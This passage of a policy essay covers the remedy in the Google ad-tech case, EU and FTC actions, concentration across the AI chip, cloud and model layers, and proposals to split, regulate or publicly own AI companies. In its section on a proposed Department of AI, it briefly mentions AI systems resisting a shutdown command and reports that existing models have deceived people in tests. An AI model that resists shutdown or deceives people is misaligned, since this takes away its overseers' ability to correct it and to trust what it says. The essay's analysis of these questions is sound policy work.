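- For each advertisement, Google must provide a file showing the competing prices, any adjustments, and why the winner won.

AdX charges publishers 20 percent of each sale. The government's own expert estimated that ending the Unified Pricing Rules would by itself lower the fee to about 16.6 percent, close to what rivals charge. On $100 of advertising, the publisher would then receive $83.40 instead of $80.

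A monitor with access to Google's documents, employees and source code will oversee the order, assisted by a technical committee. Brinkema expected Google to finish the changes within 15 months. The rules will apply worldwide for six years, although the government had asked for 15 years. She refused to make Google put half its net revenue from AdX and DFP into a fund, or to apply the rules to DV360, a tool for large advertisers.

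The rules may matter less than they would have a few years ago. The share of advertisements placed through AdWords that went to traditional display space fell from more than 40 percent in 2019 to 11 percent by 2025, according to Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing*. AI companies are also building their own advertising systems, which the order does not cover.

The order still needs a final judgment. On October 2, 2026, the two sides gave Brinkema a 41-page draft with their competing wordings in brackets. They disagree over deadlines, access to data and the monitor's powers (Rijo, 2026, *DOJ seeks 6 months, Google 12, to open its ad exchange*). Under Google's version, publishers outside the United States could wait up to 24 months. Digiday reports that the parties were still working on the judgment in mid-November. Google says it will appeal the finding that it broke the law, and the Justice Department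 said in September that it was considering its options.

### Europe's unfinished decision

The European Commission has investigated much the same conduct since 2021 and reached a different preliminary view of the remedy. In 2023 it said that only the sale of part of Google's advertising business would end the company's conflicts of interest. It fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025 for favoring its own advertising services. Constantin (2026) notes in *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* that the competition commissioner, Teresa Ribera, again demanded an end to those conflicts in October 2025.

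But the Commission first asked Google to propose a solution instead of ordering a sale. A year after the fine, it had still not decided on a breakup, according to Euractiv's *Un an après, l’UE bute à nouveau sur le démantèlement* (2026). Kirkwood writes that Brussels has not abandoned the idea.

Brinkema's decision makes a European breakup harder to justify. EU law allows a structural remedy only if no conduct remedy would be equally effective, or if an equally effective one would burden the company more. Google can now point to a detailed set of rules that will apply in Europe too. The Commission could reply that the rules leave the conflict of interest in place, but it might have to wait several years for evidence that they had failed. A sale limited to Europe would also divide a system that Google runs worldwide.

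### Meta wins before the question of remedy

In 2020, the FTC sued to undo Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, which made Meta look like one of the best candidates for a divestiture. In November 2025, Judge James Boasberg ruled that the FTC had failed to prove that Meta currently had a monopoly, so the case ended without a decision on whether a breakup would work.

The FTC had defined the market as apps for keeping up with friends and family, which left out TikTok and YouTube. Boasberg thought this no longer described how people used Meta's products. Americans spent only 17 percent of their time on Facebook, and 7 percent of their time on Instagram, looking at posts from friends. They spent much of the rest watching short videos like those on TikTok. The FTC's case failed when he counted TikTok as a competitor.

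Judge James Boasberg did not have to decide whether Meta had held a monopoly when it bought Instagram and WhatsApp, because the FTC needed to show a violation that was continuing or about to happen. That requirement avoids breaking up a firm over a problem that competition has already solved, but it also allows a company to profit from an illegal purchase for years and then keep it if the market changes before the trial. Meta's trial took place in 2025, more than a decade after it bought Instagram.

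The FTC has appealed the Meta ruling, and the D.C. Circuit will hear the case in the same month as the Google search appeal (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*). Government cases against Amazon and Apple have not yet gone to trial.

### Can supervision work if the incentive stays the same?

Google will still earn a fee on sales through AdX but not on sales through other exchanges, so it has the same reason as before to favor AdX. Critics expect it to look for ways to do so. The Justice Department warned that Google could manipulate its algorithms "in ways too difficult to detect", according to Boston 25 News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business*. Google estimates that the technology handles 55 million requests a second, so the monitor will have to rely on samples, source code and complaints.

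Montoya cites trial evidence that Google introduced new tactics whenever it withdrew old ones, and that it had violated remedies ordered by authorities in other countries. Live Nation exploited a loosely worded order for nine years, which gives her argument some support.

Brinkema answered that "[l]ack of trust alone" could not justify a divestiture. Courts presume that companies will obey their orders, and can punish them for contempt if they don't. She also expected private lawsuits to restrain Google. *Google Will Seek To Pause Ad Tech Case For DOJ Appeal* (Perlman, 2026) reports that Google has since said it will ask a New York court to postpone one of those cases, due for trial in April, while it appeals her ruling.

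The judge's order leaves a gap in the area that most worries critics. The government asked for general bans on evading the order and on retaliating against customers, but she rejected its versions as too vague. Federal rules require an injunction to state clearly what it forbids, which is fair to a company that faces punishment for disobeying. But if Google invents a tactic that no specific rule covers, the monitor may be able to do little more than report it.

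Defenders of the decisions say that courts should correct proven violations and let competition determine the market's structure. National Law Review concludes that the bar for breakups is high, "as it should be". The U.S. Department of Justice's 2008 report, since withdrawn, similarly said that a remedy should restore the opportunity to compete without dictating the result. If a firm had a lawful monopoly before it broke the law, a proper remedy might end the violation but leave the monopoly in place.

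That reasoning fits the search case better than the advertising case. The same report accepted that restoring competition might mean dismantling a firm that acquired its monopoly illegally, and Brinkema had found that Google did. Her remedy isn't especially modest either. She specified which programs must connect to one another and what Google must disclose about each auction, and she gave a monitor access to its code. This is much closer to regulating an industry than to banning a few contracts. A sale would have changed the market more abruptly but might have needed fewer rules afterward.

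Both judges also rejected the compromise of ordering a sale only if the milder remedies failed. Such a threat would have given Google a reason to make those remedies work, but it would have been hard to decide what counted as failure. Digiday points out that competitors still have to persuade advertisers to use them. The Trade Desk, a large independent rival to Google's buying tools, reported a slight fall in revenue in the third quarter of 2026 amid growing competition from Amazon. If AdX still dominates after the six years, a judge may find it hard to tell whether Google evaded the rules or customers preferred to stay.

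## How concentrated is control over advanced AI, and will it last?

Judge Mehta declined to break up Google, partly because he expected AI companies to challenge it. But some of those companies' own suppliers face almost no competition. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, divide the AI supply chain into four layers: hardware, cloud computing, models and applications. In their example, ChatGPT passed a request for a joke to OpenAI's GPT-4 model, which ran in Microsoft's cloud on chips designed by Nvidia and made by the Taiwanese company TSMC.

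### From chipmaking machines to chatbots

The hardware layer contains three businesses. At the bottom, ASML of the Netherlands has a monopoly on the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the most advanced chips.

The next business is fabrication, making chips that other companies have designed. TSMC had a record 72.5 percent of this market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung was second with 5.9 percent and China's SMIC third with 5.4 percent, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). The shares of the five largest firms alone produce a concentration index of about 5,350, roughly three times the threshold above which US agencies consider a market highly concentrated. These figures include chips for phones and cars, and TSMC's share of the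 most advanced chips is higher.

Chip design has more competitors. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the AI research group Epoch AI, tracks five large designers that together account for the large majority of the world's AI computing power: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Nvidia has long been the leader, but Epoch AI estimates that Google's own chips helped make Google the largest holder of AI computing power by the end of 2025. Google now sells these chips to other companies too. The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib point out that a giant can increase competition this way when it expands into a neighboring layer of the industry. But Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all rely on TSMC to make their best chips.

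In cloud computing, Amazon had 26 percent of the market in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19 percent and Google 16 percent, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Narechania and Sitaraman call this layer highly concentrated, but its concentration index is about 1,400, below the agencies' threshold for that label. Market shares have also shifted within a year, with Amazon losing three percentage points and Google gaining three, according to ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026).

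AI makes up only about a third of that market, though, and ownership of AI chips is more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

Only a few developers train models at or near the most capable level. In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on Epoch AI's index of general ability, with Google close behind (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). There are far more applications, because anyone can build one by paying for access to a model. ChatGPT is by far the best known, with more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026. Narechania and Sitaraman think the variety of applications is misleading, since most depend on the same few suppliers.

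### Investors that are also suppliers and rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic grew quickly by taking money from the companies that rent them computers. In January 2025, the FTC's staff published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The three cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion. In return they got shares in the developers or rights to part of their revenue, and in some cases a right to be consulted on important decisions. The developers had to spend much of the money on their investors' own cloud services. The staff worried that these terms would make it expensive for a developer to change suppliers, give investors sensitive information about a competitor, and leave other AI companies short of computing power. They did not conclude that any partnership was illegal.

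The investors have since begun to overlap. Microsoft owned about 27 percent of OpenAI after OpenAI reorganized in October 2025. The next month, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia up to $10 billion. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites two larger deals from February 2026. Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, and OpenAI raised $110 billion from investors that included Nvidia and Amazon, which was already one of Anthropic's main backers.

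Investors who own shares in rival companies may have less reason to want them to compete hard, as was the case after the breakups of Standard Oil and American Tobacco. If an investor owns 10 percent of each of two rivals, and one takes $100 million of profit from the other, the investor gains $10 million from one stake and loses $10 million from the other.

But these are minority stakes, and the investors don't run the companies. Goldstein and Salib write that Microsoft and OpenAI are in conflict about as often as they collaborate. The developers are also starting to compete with their suppliers. Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, both entered the top ten cloud providers in 2026, with 2 and 3 percent of the market. Google's position is the most complicated, because it owns part of Anthropic, supplies it with chips and competes with it to build the best model.

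### The case that AI is a natural monopoly

Narechania and Sitaraman argue that the model layer has the cost structure of a natural monopoly. Training a frontier model is a large fixed cost, but answering one more question costs very little. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, cost more than $100 million to train.

Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and one cent per question to run. A company that answers 100 billion questions has an average cost of two cents per question, while a competitor that answers 10 billion has an average cost of 11 cents. The larger company can charge less, win more customers and reduce its average cost further.

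User data could strengthen a leading developer's advantage, as it did for Google's search engine. People's questions and reactions show a developer where its model fails, so a popular model may improve faster and become more popular.

The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra made a more cautious version of the argument in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025). They accepted that competition among developers was fierce, but thought economies of scale could later tip the market toward one or a few companies. They also worried that a company active in several layers could favor its own models. Narechania and Sitaraman do not see the present competition as a reason to wait, because delay would give AI companies time to entrench themselves in politics as well as in the market.

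### Goldstein and Salib's reply

Goldstein and Salib object that a fixed cost has to be large compared with the whole market before it shuts competitors out. They estimate that OpenAI took in about $13 billion in 2025, while training a model such as GPT-5 may have cost around $1 billion and running its models perhaps $5 billion. A market of that size can support several companies.

Developing AI models may still be a natural monopoly in the strict sense, because training two models costs more than training one. But a second producer can be worth having if the fixed cost is small enough, as in the example of the island's cement works.

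Goldstein and Salib argue mainly that followers can catch up cheaply. Epoch AI researchers estimated that the cost of training a model to a given level of ability halves every eight months. In late 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending just over $5 million to train V3, a model far better than GPT-4. Critics replied that this figure left out the cost of the research behind the model. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI had research costs too, and that others can now copy DeepSeek's published methods.

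Ability also rises slowly as computing power grows. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, roughly follows a power law:

loss ∝ (computing power)^(−0.05)

Training a model with ten times the computing power reduces its loss, a measure of prediction error, by only about 11 percent, so a company with far fewer chips may not be far behind. But a small difference in loss can determine whether a model finishes a difficult task.

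Goldstein and Salib think user data has become less important because of reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems and training strengthens the behavior that leads to correct answers. For this, a developer needs engineers who can build good virtual environments, rather than millions of users. An environment might be a set of math problems with answers that a computer can check. User data may become valuable again for work that is hard to simulate. Their example is a model learning to be an electrician, which might have to watch and direct a person on a real job. Building and running the environments also takes money and chips, so these may replace user data as a barrier to competition.

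Finally, they draw on Aghion and Howitt's work to argue that a little market power may encourage innovation. They think AI may already be close to the best balance, because a leader can profit from a new model for only a few months before followers catch up. So they would do nothing about market power for now, and they especially oppose price regulation, because nobody knows which research will succeed.

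### Has the market tipped?

No single company had taken over the model layer by late 2026. Three developers were close together at the top, and Goldstein and Salib count four that could plausibly claim to have had the best model in the last few years. Two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, were startups that overtook Google despite its early lead. Prices have also fallen quickly. In 2025, OpenAI charged $10 for its o3 model to read a million tokens (the pieces of text that models process), but $1.25 for its more capable successor, GPT-5.

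Customers may also want more than one model, because models have different strengths. So far, this evidence fits Goldstein and Salib's account better than it fits the natural-monopoly argument.

But the cost of staying at the frontier is rising. In another analysis that Goldstein and Salib cite, Epoch AI found in 2024 that the cost of training the largest models was doubling every eight months. If both trends continued, a model that cost a leader $1 billion would cost a follower $500 million eight months later, and by then the leader would be spending $2 billion on its next one. After two years, matching the original model would cost $125 million, but training a new frontier model would cost $8 billion, which very few companies could afford.

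More recent figures support the same conclusion. Epoch AI's Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Much of this money pays for answering customers' questions, which isn't a fixed cost. But a leading developer and any competitor at the frontier also have to pay for years of experiments. Goldstein and Salib understate the cost of competing there because they compare revenue with the cost of a single training run.

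The leaders may also take a growing share of chips. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, a developer whose purchases of computing power grew fourfold a year would increase its share of sales by 60 percent a year.

The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports that the five largest owners of AI computing power were increasing their infrastructure spending by about 70 percent a year, while the cash from their operations grew by only 23 percent. That can't go on for long, and money may run short before chips do. A shortage of money might slow the leaders and let others catch up, or it might drive out companies that can't borrow or raise tens of billions of dollars.

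### How far behind are open-weight models?

Many of the followers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures their delay as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a combined index of tests. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on November 4, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. No better open-weight model had appeared by December 3, so the gap had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

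Other estimates use different tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, looks only at cybersecurity, as does an analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute covered in The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* (2026). Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox and an advocate of open models, compared the length of the tasks that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. An older analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, separates tests with published questions from those with private questions.

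| Estimate | What it measures | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, December 2026 | About 3 months |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Length of tasks, September 2026 | About 4.4 months |
| AI Security Institute, in The Decoder | Cybersecurity, July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Published tests | 4–6 months |
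| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8–10 months |

The gap is longer on private tests, which suggests that published tests overstate how capable open-weight models are, perhaps because developers can prepare for the questions. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz similarly thought that an earlier Kimi model probably did better on tests than in practical use. Raschka notes that companies may also have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models. Three months is therefore probably the short end of the range.

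Even so, open-weight models put pressure on prices. Mozilla found that in early September the best open-weight model scored three points below the closed leader and cost 60 percent as much. Open-weight models also made up eight of the ten most used in August on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers choose among hundreds of models. But closed models accounted for 96 percent of spending on models there between May and September 2025. The usage and spending figures are about a year apart and so not directly comparable, but they suggest that customers use cheap models for a lot of routine work and still pay much more for the best.

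People who download a model still depend on the other layers of the supply chain. Mozilla's suggested setup for Kimi K3 needs at least 64 AI chips, so most users would have to rent them or pay someone else to run the model. The best open-weight model that fits on a single server, according to Mozilla, scored about 10 points lower than the leading one. Narechania and Sitaraman had already warned that open models would be an imperfect substitute for other competition.

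### Why a few months can matter

A model four months behind the leaders may be good enough for a customer who wants help with bookkeeping, and its availability limits what the leaders can charge. A similar lag can matter much more in a contest for power. For example, a company or government six months ahead in hacking could break into systems before their owners had comparable tools to find the weaknesses.

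A lead of a few months would matter more if AI sped up AI research. Mozilla estimates that closed models can complete tasks twice as long every 5.5 months. At that rate, a model with a 4.4-month lead could complete tasks about 1.7 times as long (2^0.8). If research became five times as fast, the doubling time would fall to 1.1 months, and the same lead would mean tasks 16 times as long (2⁴). Mowshowitz's remark that "the months are denser now" makes a similar point about the present.

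This calculation assumes that the follower's research speeds up too. If it doesn't, the delay itself would grow. A leader could also keep its best model for its own researchers. Mowshowitz believes Kimi K3 was trained partly on the outputs of Anthropic's models, and a follower can't train on the outputs of a model it can't use. The leader would give up some sales, so it might gain power without the high prices or profits that antitrust officials look for.

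But several things could keep a leader from pulling far ahead. Mozilla calculates that open-weight models have been doubling in ability every 3.9 months, faster than closed ones, and would catch up in less than a year if both trends held. Research may also speed up less than fivefold, because experiments need chips as well as ideas. Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks drawn from its own work, and Mantell and Stewart reported that the models could not yet replace its staff.

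Chips particularly constrain companies that own few of them. Epoch AI roughly estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had less than a quarter of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. A developer that made a breakthrough would still need more computing power from cloud companies and chip suppliers, which could demand a high price or a share of control. Google would need their help less because it has a leading developer, its own chips and the most computing power, although it too depends on TSMC to make chips.

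### Who decides inside each company?

A firm can also be powerful without having market power. Goldstein and Salib imagine a world economy of $672 trillion in 2045, in which four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year. Competition holds their profit margins to 1 percent, so customers pay little more than the cost of the service. The four companies' systems do about 6 percent of the world's economic activity. The companies could still decide how those systems behave and whom to refuse.

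Measures of market concentration don't count how many people control the firms. Ten equal firms have a concentration index of only 1,000, but if one person controls each, ten people still control the industry. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes, so the other shareholders can't remove him. An independent trust can choose most of Anthropic's directors. Adding competitors would not change who controls either company.

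Formal control of an AI company may not be enough to direct it. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and Altman was back within five days. The directors had the legal power to remove him, but the company could not operate without its staff. Employees might also use this leverage to oppose a leader. If AI systems took over most of a company's research, its leaders would have less to fear from a walkout, even if the company still had several strong competitors.

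## What would it mean to split, regulate or publicly own AI companies?

Google rents out computers, designs chips and trains AI models, so it both supplies other AI developers and competes with them. Some reformers want to split companies like this into separate businesses. Others would keep them whole and either regulate how they treat rivals or give the public part ownership.

### Separating the layers

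The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, discussed separating cloud computing from chip design and model development in *Computational Power and AI* (2023). The same year, the Open Markets Institute, an antimonopoly group, argued in *AI in the Public Interest* that governments should treat cloud computing as essential infrastructure and separate it from large technology companies' other businesses. Narechania and Sitaraman also recommend structural separation, among other tools, for AI.

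A strict separation would make Google give up either its cloud business or the team that builds its Gemini models. Amazon and Microsoft would face the same choice, as would SpaceX, which sells cloud services and owns xAI.

Separating cloud computing from model development is meant to prevent foreclosure, in which a cloud company shuts out rival developers by withholding computing power. When chips are scarce, a cloud company with its own models has a reason to supply its own researchers first, much as the coal-owning railways kept wagons from independent mines. It may also learn a rival's plans from the rival's orders. This is a practical place to split a company because model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic already rent computers under contract, and an independent Gemini developer could do the same.

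But that developer would lose the search profits that now pay for its research. It would have to raise tens of billions of dollars, and might have to turn to other cloud companies. Separation could therefore leave fewer developers at the frontier. The case for separating chips from cloud computing is weaker still. Google and Amazon design two of the few serious alternatives to Nvidia's chips, and they could afford to start partly because their own data centers were certain to buy what they designed.

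A rule could also bar model developers from offering applications. OpenAI would then have to sell off ChatGPT and earn its money by supplying models for other companies' products. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) describes the conflict of interest that such a rule would remove. Cursor, a coding application, was one of Anthropic's best customers when Anthropic launched a competing product, Claude Code, in February 2025. A year later, Anthropic released tools for legal and financial work, and shares in RELX and Thomson Reuters, which sell software to those professions, fell sharply.

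Brookings still rejects the ban, because customers benefit from the skills that model developers bring to areas like coding. (Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft all donate to Brookings.) It would also be hard to distinguish a model from an application. A basic chatbot is little more than a model with a text box, and developers increasingly train models to use the same tools that their applications provide.

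### Could a court split one developer in two?

A split between layers doesn't create a second company in either layer. To do that, a court would have to divide a developer such as Anthropic. According to figures from the investment firm Menlo Ventures that Brookings cites, Anthropic had 40 percent of business customers' spending on models in late 2025, OpenAI had 27 percent and Google had 21 percent. Those shares give a concentration index of at least 2,770. Dividing Anthropic into two equal halves would lower that minimum to 1,970, still above the agencies' threshold for a highly concentrated market.

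An AI model is in one respect easier to divide among successor companies than a railway, because its weights are a computer file that each company could copy in full. But the copy would lose much of its value within months as rivals released better models, and each successor would then depend on its researchers and chips to build a replacement.

A court splitting an AI company could divide its chips between two successors. If loss, a measure of a model's prediction error, falls with computing power as Kaplan and colleagues found, a successor that trained its next model with half the computing power would have a loss about 3.5 percent higher (2^0.05 ≈ 1.035). That may be tolerable, though the two companies would also repeat many of each other's experiments.

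The researchers are harder to divide, because a court can't stop them from resigning. If most of them preferred one successor, the other might keep the weights and chips but have too few researchers to build a competitive new model. They could also all leave for a rival, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do in 2023. The split would also give thieves a second company to steal the same weights from. These problems help explain why most proposals would cut between layers.

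### Shareholdings and acquisitions

Unwinding the investments that link rival companies would be simpler, because an investor can sell shares without moving any servers. Without stakes like those the FTC (2025) studied, an investor would have less reason to hold back from competing with a rival and less access to its secrets.

In November 2024, as part of the search case, the Justice Department asked Judge Mehta to make Google sell its stake in Anthropic. It dropped the request the following March, warning that a forced sale might have unintended consequences for AI. Money from Google and Amazon had helped Anthropic become one of Google's strongest competitors, so cutting off such investment could protect the largest tech companies instead of weakening them. A milder rule would let investors keep their shares but take away their rights to confidential information and to a say in important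 decisions.

Blocking mergers is the least disruptive way to keep companies separate, but AI companies can get much of what a merger would give them by hiring another company's staff and licensing its technology. Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a model developer, in 2024 and paid to license its technology. In 2025, Google reportedly paid $2.4 billion to license technology from Windsurf, a coding startup, and hired its chief executive and some of its researchers. Merger rules that covered only purchases of companies would miss deals like these.

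### Serving rivals on equal terms

Even if a company is allowed to both sell a model and compete with the model's buyers, a regulator can require it to treat those buyers fairly. Narechania and Sitaraman take this idea from the law of railways and utilities. Their proposals include duties to serve customers without discrimination, rules that make systems work together, and price regulation. They argue for setting these rules in advance because lawsuits after the fact are likely to work less well.

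Model developers have already cut off competitors. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use its models to build a competing product without its approval. According to Brookings, Anthropic ended Windsurf's access in 2025, when OpenAI was about to buy the startup. That August it cut off OpenAI, which it accused of using Claude to test the unreleased GPT-5. In January 2026 it blocked xAI, which had been using Claude through Cursor. The Google and OpenAI terms that Brookings quotes are narrower. They ban customers from developing competing models but don't mention competing applications.

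A report from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, which Sitaraman directs, recommends banning "unreasonable discrimination against similarly situated customers". Brookings supports the idea but doubts that current antitrust law could achieve it, because even monopolists can often lawfully refuse to deal with competitors. Congress would probably have to pass a new law.

One objection is that customers don't need the protection, because a coding company that loses Claude can switch to a model from OpenAI or Google, or to a Chinese open-weight model. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell coding tools, so each has a reason to refuse the same customers.

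A more serious difficulty is deciding which customers are similarly situated. Cursor wants Claude to serve programmers, while xAI could use Claude's answers to train a rival model. A rule that protected Cursor would have to let Anthropic refuse xAI, even when xAI's requests arrive through Cursor. A developer also needs to be free to refuse a customer it suspects of planning a cyberattack, but it could use this as an excuse to exclude a competitor. It could also keep serving a rival but give its own application each new model a month early. A regulator would have to specify release dates and response speeds as well as access, or risk an order as weak as Live Nation's.

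### What competition authorities were investigating in late 2026

The European Commission has already ordered Meta to give rival AI assistants access to WhatsApp. Meta had changed WhatsApp's terms, which shut out other companies' assistants and left users with only Meta's. When the Commission objected, Meta offered access for a fee. *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) reports that the Commission considered the fee too high for competitors to survive. In June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore the old terms while its investigation continued, for up to three years. Meta said it would appeal and called the order "regulatory overreach".

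The Commission published its full reasoning in October. The Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals didn't need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified excluding them, according to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. The temporary order avoids the long delay of the Google shopping case, but it may prove to be a mistake if the Commission eventually clears Meta.

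The Commission was also deciding whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses should be designated gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act. In June it took the preliminary view that both should, and CNA reports that they would face new conditions as well as the law's existing duties. On December 4, *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way* (Hale, 2026) still described the designation as a possibility. In December 2025 the Commission had also opened an investigation into Google's use of publishers' content for AI.

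In the United States, the FTC has been investigating Microsoft since late 2024, including whether its licenses make it expensive to run Windows and Office on other companies' clouds. Sophia reports in *FTC ramps up scrutiny of Microsoft over AI, cloud practices, questions rivals* that the agency has also asked how Microsoft bundles AI with its other software, and has sent demands for information to at least half a dozen competitors. News Ghana's *US Regulators Intensify Microsoft Antitrust Probe Over Cloud Practices* says that about a third of the questions in an earlier demand to Microsoft concerned AI. One concern was that Microsoft might have dropped its own AI projects after investing in OpenAI. Kim (2026) notes in *2 Microsoft Matters Could Help Shape AI Antitrust Outlook* that new details emerged in June 2026.

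The FTC is reportedly investigating OpenAI and Anthropic too, but over risks to consumers (Deutscher, 2026, *FTC reportedly investigating OpenAI, Anthropic over potential consumer risks*).

### Should a regulator set prices?

The WhatsApp case shows how a duty to give access can turn into price regulation. Access was of little use to rivals at Meta's price, so the Commission had to decide what they should pay. A duty to sell access to AI models could lead to the same problem.

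Goldstein and Salib oppose price rules for AI because they expect such rules to slow innovation. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on each of five research projects, and only one produces a model that people will buy. If the regulator lets prices cover only the cost of the successful project, the developer loses $4 billion and has little reason to try again. If the regulator counts the failures too, it has to judge which were reasonable bets, though it knows far less about them than the developer does. Rate-of-return regulation could also encourage developers to buy even more chips, since they would earn a return on each one.

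Narechania and Sitaraman answer this kind of objection by arguing that regulation can increase innovation, because companies that build on AI are more likely to invest if they can count on fair access. But that is a better argument for equal treatment than for a price cap. The price of a given level of AI ability has been falling quickly without regulation, so a cap on model prices would have little to correct at present. Price rules make more sense where one supplier has few rivals and its technology changes slowly. ASML and TSMC come closest to having no rivals, but chipmaking technology keeps changing, and an American regulator would have no direct authority over a Dutch or Taiwanese company's prices.

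### A Department of AI

The strongest regulatory proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced in September 2026. It would create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until the department had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

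The department would monitor advanced systems throughout their development and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as resisting a shutdown command. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years. According to the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, companies would face a "corporate death penalty". This presumably means that the government could dissolve them.

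The bill aims to prevent a catastrophe rather than high prices. It would permanently ban superintelligence, but its sponsors have struggled to define the term. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar from early September, covered any system that could "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, which arguably describes models already on sale. Their later announcement narrowed this to systems that exceed human abilities across most domains. The bill would also ban systems with certain warning signs, including the ability to deceive people. Existing models have deceived people in tests, so whether the ban covered them would depend on how the department measured that ability.

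Casar acknowledged that some critics, including people in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement because foreign developers could continue their work. The bill directs the department to seek such agreements, but the pause doesn't depend on them. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for AI safety, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach".

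The department could also strengthen the largest companies. A startup would need the same approvals as Google but have less money to pay for lawyers and tests. The Civil Aeronautics Board used similar power to protect the established airlines. The department's secretary would answer to the president, who could approve a friendly company's model and delay a critic's. Congress could reduce this danger by setting deadlines, requiring the department to publish its reasons for each decision and letting applicants appeal to a court.

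An earlier bill, AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would instead use an existing department, with the Secretary of Energy running an evaluation program for advanced AI. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the Sanders-Casar bill, but Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave it little chance of passing in a Republican Congress.

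### Public computers and public models

A government could also build its own AI and let private companies compete with it, which Narechania and Sitaraman call a public option. In *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), Sitaraman and Alex Pascal argued that the US government should develop its own AI capacity to depend less on contractors. Universities and small companies could also use government-owned computers instead of relying on a potential competitor's.

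Small public AI projects already exist. Since 2024, a pilot program called the National AI Research Resource has given American researchers computing time, some of it donated by technology companies. In 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing center released Apertus, an open model whose weights and training data anyone can inspect. It was far less capable than the leading commercial models.

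The main objection to a public AI developer is cost. Anthropic now spends more on computing in a quarter than the US National Science Foundation spends on everything in a typical year. A public developer would also have to buy most of its chips from the same few suppliers, much as the towns of Concord and Wellesley depended on Boston Edison for their power.

A less ambitious public option could still be useful. Researchers could use publicly owned computers to test the safety of commercial models, and a public service could guarantee schools and hospitals access to a basic model. Neither would do much to limit the power of the companies with the best models.

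### Public ownership of half of each company

Sanders's other bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate in June 2026, would give a public fund half the shares of every company with more than $200 million a year in AI revenue. It covers chips, data centers and advanced robots as well as large AI models. Sanders argued in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that the public should help decide the future of the technology instead of leaving it to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs".

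The companies would pay in new shares. If a company had 100 shares, it would issue another 100 to the fund, and a founder who held 60 percent of the votes would be left with 30 percent. The fund couldn't outvote all the other shareholders together, but it could block any proposal that needed a majority. At a company with many small shareholders, some of whom never vote, the fund would usually win.

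A commission of seven people would cast the fund's votes and choose its representatives on each company's board. They would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at the expense of profits.

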